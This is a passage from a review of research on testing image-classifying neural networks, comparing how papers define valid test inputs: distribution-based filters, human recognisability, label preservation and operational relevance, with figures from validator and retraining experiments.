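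The judge examined 148,314 apparent failures from the main method and confirmed 81.7% of them. It found that the correct answer had changed in 14.8%, and it called the input invalid or abstained in 2.1%. In the remaining 1.4%, the tested model had given an acceptable answer with different wording. Nine graduate students then labelled samples of the verdicts, with two people on each input and a third to settle disagreements. Depending on the task and the type of failure, they agreed with the judge on 88.8% to 94.6% of the sampled failures it had confirmed. They agreed with 85% to 95% of its sampled rejections.

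These figures allow a rough version of the accept-everything comparison. If both kinds of verdict are right 90% of the time, the judge is right about 90% of apparent failures. Counting every apparent failure as real would be right on

0.817 × 0.9 + 0.183 × 0.1 ≈ 75%

The judge therefore leads by about 15 points, and most of its rejections were correct, which was not true of DAIV or SelfOracle on any dataset. The 15-point estimate is rough because the students checked only 20 to 40 inputs in most groups, and all the rejections they checked were of inputs with changes to both picture and text.

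A stronger model is unlikely to explain the improvement, since Llama-4-Maverick is older than GPT-5.1. The reference answer probably helped, because deciding whether a donut is still brown is easier than deciding whether an image is valid with no reference. Such models may also handle photographs better than tiny digits. Nobody has tested the two arrangements on the same images, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

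The judge also has weaknesses. In 2.8% of the apparent failures with both picture and text altered, it gave contradictory verdicts on a version with only one of them altered, first finding that the original answer still held and then marking that same answer wrong. Duan and colleagues report 95.6% agreement between the judge and people on 90 pictures that the generator had only encoded and rebuilt. But according to the judge, rebuilding changed the correct answer in only 2% to 6% of such cases, so a judge that accepted all 90 pictures would have scored about as well.

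### A score for a setting, not an image

Another approach leaves individual images aside and scores the alteration. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, tested networks under combinations of changes such as noise, brightness and contrast, each at a severity from 0 to 5. To separate fair combinations from ruinous ones, they used the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a pretrained network extracts. With f and f′ standing for the features of two unaltered images, g and g′ for those of two altered ones, and k for a measure of similarity,

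KID = E[k(f, f′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(f, g)]

Each term is an average over pairs of images. The result is near zero if the network represents the two sets similarly, and it grows as those representations diverge.

For street photographs, Arif and colleagues judged by eye that settings with a KID of up to about 0.06 were generally valid. Two combinations with the same total severity had KIDs of 0.044 and 0.088, and only the first looked acceptable, so the KID provided information that the severity numbers alone did not.

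KID did less well on CIFAR-10. The researchers show two photographs under the same two settings, which have KIDs of 0.209 and 0.146, and observe that an identifiable picture and an unidentifiable one can have the same score. Some pictures with the higher score were also easier to identify than others with the lower score.

The equal scores are unavoidable because KID is calculated for a whole setting, so every photograph altered in the same way gets the same value. A level of noise that hides a small grey bird may leave a red lorry clear. A tester can use KID to choose which settings to try, but not to pick out the ruined images within a setting. The frost limits that Hu and colleagues derived from average human performance have the same weakness. The examples also reflect only the researchers' own impressions, since they had no panel judge the pictures.

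### Fives and pizzas

The rates in Riccio and Tonella's study come from one classifier per dataset and one expected label per classifier. A 5 needs only a small change to become a 3, a 6 or a 9, so a study that started from 0s might have found that more images kept their label. Pizza images may keep their label unusually easily, since almost any round, colourful patch resembles a pizza. DEEPNAQQAL's results depend on the same choices, because its digits are the same images and its new photographs all started from pizza.

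The images are also small, apart from the ImageNet ones. At 32 × 32 pixels, a house number can be hard to read even before it is altered, which probably contributed to the 134 disputed SVHN images. Crowd workers are adequate judges of digits and pizza, but the results don't carry over to X-rays or power lines. The study also used only images that a classifier had got wrong, so it is still unknown how often validators and people agree about images that a classifier gets right. A validator that cleans up a whole test set would have to handle those too.

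The ranking of the tools could change if it also took into account whether an input could occur in use. DLFuzz produced the most sound failures on MNIST, 98 out of 100, so a tester choosing by readability and labels alone would pick it. But DLFuzz computes its noise pixel by pixel to make one particular network fail. A postcode reader that no attacker can reach might never receive any of those 98 inputs from its scanner.

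## How testing papers have mixed the notions

Papers on testing use the word "valid" for different properties, so two researchers can agree about every image DLFuzz generates and still disagree about whether its digits are valid. This causes confusion when a paper defines validity by one property and measures another, or when a later paper repeats a percentage without the definition of validity used to calculate it.

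### From meaningful errors to valid inputs

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) objected in *Cats are not fish* that generators produced thousands of errors with no evidence of whether these were "meaningful errors", caused by "quality issues of the model", or came from outliers that the network couldn't handle for lack of training data. Their study covered 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. They compared five methods of out-of-distribution detection and applied the best one to the output of eight kinds of alteration and six testing criteria. Some alterations, but not others, tended to push images out of the distribution.

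They also retrained networks on the errors. Taking the distribution into account beat ignoring it by up to 21.5%, though this was the best result among many comparisons, not a typical gain. The result also only concerns retraining, and an error that is poor training material can still be one the network's owner needs to know about.

A year later, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021) went further and described an error from a different distribution as "not relevant to the DL [deep learning] task". The 2020 distinction concerned the cause of an error, but the 2021 paper uses the same detector to judge whether the error matters to the task, which is a question about intended use.

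Dola and colleagues did something similar in their notation. When they contrast neural networks with ordinary software, V is the set of inputs for which the specification requires a normal answer. Later in the introduction, they write of "the training distribution, V", which a generative model can learn. The two definitions agree if the training examples represent everything the network has to handle, and Dola and colleagues assume that they are representative. But suppose a network must read road signs in all weather and its training data includes none in snow. Under the specification, a snowy stop sign is in V and the right output is "stop". If V is instead the training distribution, the sign falls outside it, and the gap in the data changes the right output to the error value e.

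Riccio and Tonella again based validity on human judgment, calling an input invalid if it is "not recognisable as part of the input domain". Their abstract then reports that automated validators judged 84% of the generated inputs valid. The crowd workers had no part in that figure, although a reader who combines it with the definition will conclude that people could recognise 84% of the images.

### Several standards in one paper

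*Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) defines invalid inputs as "out of the learned distribution" but takes human answers as the ground truth. For MNIST, people named the digit or answered that the image showed either no handwritten digit or a number outside the ten classes, such as 11. For frames from a car's camera, they judged whether the picture was likely to come from real driving, which the paper explained as seeing the road clearly and being able to steer with confidence.

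The digit question measures recognition. The driving question combines recognition with operational relevance, although the two can give different answers. Cars do meet thick fog, for example, but the driver can't see the road clearly in it. Neither question measures whether an input is likely under the training distribution. If a validator rejects a readable digit because of faint noise, the experiment counts the rejection as a mistake, even though the digit may well be unlikely under that distribution.

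Zhang and colleagues compared four validators with the human answers and found average accuracies between 49% and 77%. They then added a validator's score to each gradient-based generator's search. The share of images that people accepted rose by 2 to 10 percentage points in four of eight combinations and stayed the same in the others, three of which were already at 100%. Although every image in the new sets had passed the validator that guided its search, people still rejected 17% of the digits with small black patches and 15% of the driving frames with altered lighting.

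Ghobari and colleagues use three notions of validity in one introductory paragraph. They first say that valid inputs "fall within the expected distribution" of the training data. They then give Riccio and Tonella's definition, which is based on human recognition. They introduce it with "In particular", as a special case of the distributional standard, though an input can meet either standard and fail the other. Finally, they warn of errors that could never occur within the system's "intended operational boundaries". When they labelled their images, they used a further standard, whether the altered picture was a legitimate modification of the original, which includes keeping its label.

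Their project, which added Canadian weather to photographs from South Korea, also conflicts with the definition that opens the paragraph. If valid inputs had to resemble the existing data, the most convincing snow scenes would have been among the first rejected.

The paper also presents an autoencoder's score as Riccio and Tonella's method of validation, when they were testing other researchers' autoencoders against human judgement. A reader who knows their work only through this description would associate them with the distributional standard they were checking.

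Guo and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, say that valid inputs should be recognisable to people and also "maintain naturalness" after alteration. Naturalness is close to realism, so the recognisable dog with green fur would fail this second requirement. The automated checks listed in the survey measure different properties. Some compute the distance between an image and its seed, which is relevant to label preservation. Others, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The survey also describes the output of Dola's density-guided search as "semantically valid", although the search checks only a density score.

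The survey's reference lists show that researchers often don't check whether generated inputs are valid. The survey lists 18 studies with automated validity checks and 18 with manual ones. Ten appear in both groups, so 26 made some check. Of the 36 studies that reported the number or proportion of error-revealing inputs they generated, 16 appear in neither group. The same is true of 11 of the 19 studies that retrained a network on generated inputs.

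### The word in 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one meaning of validity. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* describes valid inputs as "plausible and human-recognizable" but reports two kinds of validity. People judge one of them. The other, "screening validity", requires the classifier under test to assign the requested class with enough confidence and a large enough lead over the next class, and the image must also pass limits on similarity. The classifier's output therefore affects which images count as valid tests of it. If the classifier misreads a clear generated 5 at the start, the screening removes that image, even though the misreading is a true misclassification.

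Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, do not define a valid input. They look for "corner cases", which they describe as rare inputs in low-probability regions. To make them, they apply "realistic perturbations from the operational domain", such as fog, blur and brightness changes, to seed images that the network classifies correctly. They drop the usual limits on distance from the seed because fog and blur change the whole picture.

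One of their search rules reverses the distributional standard. It scores an image by

LSC(x) = −log f̂(x)

where f̂ is a density fitted to the network's internal features for the training images. The program keeps an altered image if its score is higher than its parent's, so the search moves towards unfamiliar features. Dola's search adds a likelihood score with the opposite sign and moves towards familiar pixels. The two scores use different representations, so an image could do well on both, but one group rewards the unfamiliarity that the other penalises.

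Vekariya and colleagues also consider whether people can recognise the image. They show a house number 6 that a person can still clearly identify after a contrast change, but that the network classifies as a 5. They left out CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution and ambiguous labels make altered images hard to recognise, yet they included CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size.

### The argument for discarding unfamiliar failures

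Behind the use of a distribution filter lies an argument that papers seldom write out in full:

1. A network can be expected to work only on inputs from its training distribution.
2. A density model shows whether an input comes from that distribution.
3. A failure on any other input is therefore not a fault of the network.
4. The tester may therefore discard it.

Learning theory gives the opening claim real support. If a tester draws n independent examples from a distribution P, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within

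√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points. Now suppose that the inputs come from another distribution Q, with the same rule for correct labels. A standard bound is

err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If Q produces only inputs that P never produces, TV is 1, and the bound allows the network to be wrong every time.

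However, the theory covers only average performance inside the distribution, which is too weak to support the argument. If one training image in 10,000 shows a tunnel, a network can misclassify every tunnel and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), an overview, makes the related point that distribution-aware testing can find more meaningful faults but can't provide a deterministic guarantee of safety.

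The word "expected" also has two meanings here. An engineer may expect a network to fail in snow, meaning they predict that it will, while the customer expects it to work because they paid for an all-weather system. Learning theory supports the engineer's prediction, but the intended use requires the network to work in snow, even if its training set had no photographs of snow.

Even the prediction is uncertain for a particular detector. Berend counted an image as out of distribution if its score exceeded the 99th percentile of the training data. He then compared ordinary coverage-guided testing with a version that used this filter, counting the test cases that each network got right and wrong:

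| Dataset and coverage measure | Correct, before and after filtering | Errors, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, neuron coverage | 1,113 → 425 | 24,646 → 10,983 |
| CIFAR-10, k-multisection | 59,255 → 58,932 | 3,656 → 3,299 |
| MNIST, neuron coverage | 999 → 208 | 12,332 → 10,757 |
| MNIST, k-multisection | 16,370 → 16,413 | 2,395 → 2,210 |

K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's normal range into k intervals and counts how many the tests reach. Berend's abstract gives the largest fall in errors, 55.44%, and the other three falls range from 7.7% to 12.8%.

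If the differences are the images that the filter removed, then on MNIST with neuron coverage the network classified 791 of the 2,366 removed tests (33%) correctly, but only 1.9% of those that remained. On CIFAR-10 with k-multisection coverage, it classified 48% of the removed tests correctly and 95% of the rest. These shares are rough, because one count of correct tests rises after filtering, which suggests separate runs, and the counts may include only tests that increased coverage. Still, they give little reason to treat the detector's boundary as the limit of what the network can classify correctly.

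### Whether a detector can find the boundary

Density models can score foreign images higher than their training data, which counts against the claim about these models. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typicality test succeeds in several of the hard cases. The test therefore improves on a plain density threshold, but it does not locate the boundary reliably.

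Zhang's experiment shows the difficulty on generated tests. The four validators all judged the digits that DLFuzz had made for one MNIST network:

| Validator | What it measures | Digits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | Distance from the centre of the training features | 91% |
| DeepKNN | Distance from the nearest training features | 85% |
| DAIV | Reconstruction by an autoencoder | 26% |
| PixelCNN++ | Density of the pixels | 0% |

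People accepted 92%, but they were judging whether they could see a digit, so this doesn't show that DeepSVDD models the distribution most accurately. Still, the validators are all meant to identify inputs outside the same distribution, yet a tester who relied on PixelCNN++ would discard every failure, while one who relied on DeepSVDD would keep nearly all of them. DeepSVDD also accepted all the driving frames that SINVAD had blurred, and people accepted none.

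The papers disagree partly because they try to detect different things. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined". Earlier work tried to detect new classes, such as a letter S shown to a digit classifier. Some later work tries to detect inputs on which the network will fail, so it also covers changes that preserve the label, such as a 5 on a grey envelope. A filter that removes both images discards a digit that the network should classify along with a letter for which it has no class.

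### Whose fault it is, and what to do with it

Suppose the detector is perfect and the snowy stop sign really is outside the training distribution. The failure may then have nothing to do with the network's architecture or how the developers trained it, but it is still a product failure if the product has to work in snow. The developers also chose the training data, and the gap in that data may be the defect the test found. This case falls into Sahu and Carlan's category of data that are out of distribution but within the design domain.

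Distinguishing a weak model from missing data is still useful because the two need different repairs. The distribution score can help decide who should look at a failure first.

Developers also need protection from noise, since a team with 5,000 reported failures and one afternoon has to choose which to check first. It is reasonable to start with failures on familiar images if those are easier to confirm and repair, but the team can keep the rest for later.

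The team can then check a small sample to estimate how many useful tests the filter removes. If it draws 60 of the rejected failures at random and finds none that is readable, correctly labelled and relevant, it can be 95% confident that such failures make up less than 5% of all rejected failures (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If it finds ten, the filter is removing useful tests. The check takes about an hour and does not depend on the density model being right.

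Discarding unfamiliar images is easiest to defend when the training data cover every condition of use and the detector separates those data well from everything else, because an unfamiliar image is then also irrelevant. A tester has to check that coverage against the design domain, since a density model fitted to the data can't identify conditions missing from them.

### If a person can see it

Hu and colleagues start from the people whom the system replaces. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

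1. The system takes over a task that people normally perform.
2. People can still perform it on this altered input.
3. The system should therefore perform it too, and a failure is a fault.

This argument doesn't depend on what the developers photographed, so a readable sign in snow counts as valid. It also fits how other people behave around the system. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing assumes the driver can see a person in light rain, and a car that can't would cause accidents that a human driver would avoid.

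People can recognise a dog with green fur, but the image isn't relevant to a kennel camera, which will never record one. Hu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by choosing image transformations that matched real hazards in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of ways computer vision can go wrong. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries after removing those that a single altered image can't represent. Of 50 available transformations, 45 matched a hazard. They kept the 31 whose strength could be varied continuously, then took one per hazard, leaving the eight in their experiment.

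The checklist establishes that frost can form on a lens. But the limit on the amount of frost comes from the experiment with human viewers, not from weather records or a camera in a cold chamber. People may recognise a car through frost patterns that never form on a real lens, and real frost may be too thick for people to see through.

Some systems are also meant to outperform people. A carmaker adds a thermal camera because drivers miss pedestrians in the dark, so a test set limited to what drivers can see would exclude the cases the camera was added to handle. The same applies to a network that finds signs of disease that specialists overlook. Hu and colleagues describe human performance as a minimum, and their argument doesn't support using it as a maximum.

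Testers who discard unreadable images rely on the reverse claim, that the system need not handle images people can't read. That claim doesn't follow from "if a person can see it, the system should". There may be a separate reason to leave such an image out of a classifier's score, for instance that the image doesn't contain the answer. Whether the image contains the answer depends on the image and the sensor, and a person's failure to read it is only evidence that the answer is missing.

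For a table of loan applications or a raw radar return, the argument can't begin, because nobody recognises the right answer by looking.

Filters based on data distribution and on human ability can disagree about which test inputs to keep, as one of Ghobari's valid snow scenes shows. An expert can inspect the equipment in it, so a filter based on human ability would keep it, but a strict distribution filter could discard it for its Canadian weather. In another scene, a white-out, even an expert can't inspect the equipment. Both filters would remove that scene, although it belongs in a test of the whole product.

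### Matching the check to the purpose

Much of the confusion disappears once a tester states what the images are for. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester needs relevant inputs in the proportions found in use. Arif and colleagues calculate an aggregate robustness score by averaging the network's accuracy over all test settings. In their example of three kinds of change with six severities each, including no change, 125 of the 216 settings apply all three changes at once, so those settings get 58% of the weight. The average describes the test space fairly, but it would measure reliability on the road only if contrast, scale and blur changed together that often.

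A search for faults need not match how often different inputs occur in use, because one genuine failure proves that a fault exists. Each input still needs a correct label and a plausible way to reach the system. In tests of resistance to attack, that can be any means available to the attacker, however unlikely the input would be in normal use.

An input monitor decides whether to pass an input to the network. Its test set needs both images it should pass and images it should reject, each labeled with the decision the designers want. A monitor meant to catch new classes or likely failures should pass a snowy sign that the network reads correctly, but one meant to flag anything unfamiliar should reject it. Removing unfamiliar images from the test set beforehand would remove the cases the monitor exists to handle.

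The best experimental support for distribution filters comes from retraining. Berend made three versions of a training set, each with 10,000 errors added to the original data. The network retrained on in-distribution errors was 10.05% more accurate than one retrained on errors chosen at random. With only out-of-distribution errors, accuracy fell by an average of 54.62%. He measured accuracy on 2,000 other errors that all the testing frameworks had found. If these frameworks included the filtered one, the test images had passed the same filter as the in-distribution training errors, which would favour the network retrained on those errors.

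Wrong labels could also explain part of the damage, because an image altered heavily enough to leave the distribution may no longer fit its seed's label. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) reports that retraining on the output of two older tools, one of them DeepTest, lowered accuracy, and attributes the harm to alterations that didn't preserve the label. The paper's own generator, DeepWalk, keeps changes within a space learned for each class, and retraining on its output raised accuracy.

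Vekariya's results make distance from the training data look less harmful. The program rewarded unfamiliar images and applied no distribution filter. Retraining on the errors raised average accuracy on other generated errors from 2.82% to 80.36%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by an average of only 0.37 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, however, a seed-selection strategy that kept reusing a few seeds lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 42.77 points, while one that spread the alterations across the seeds raised it by 3.42.

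The experiments used different networks and alterations, so they don't refute Berend's finding. Vekariya and colleagues also scored the retrained networks against the seeds' labels, so a network got credit for predicting the seed's label even though that label may no longer be correct for the altered image. Someone choosing retraining data should therefore check labels before distance, use many seeds, and include ordinary examples.

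In the table, "or relabel" means that a tester can use an image whose label has changed after finding its new correct label.

| Purpose | Likely under the training data | Recognisable | Label preserved | Relevant to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the failure rate in use | Not needed | If readers supply the labels | Yes, or relabel | Yes, in the proportions of use |
| Finding faults | Not needed, but helps with sorting | If readers supply the labels | Yes, or relabel | Yes |
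| Testing resistance to attack | Not needed | If readers supply the labels | Yes, or relabel | Yes, given the attacker's access |
| Testing an input monitor | Include likely and unlikely inputs | Include readable and unreadable inputs | Not needed, but mark each input "accept" or "refuse" | Yes |
| Choosing retraining data | Not needed, but keep ordinary examples | If readers supply the labels | Yes, or relabel | Yes |
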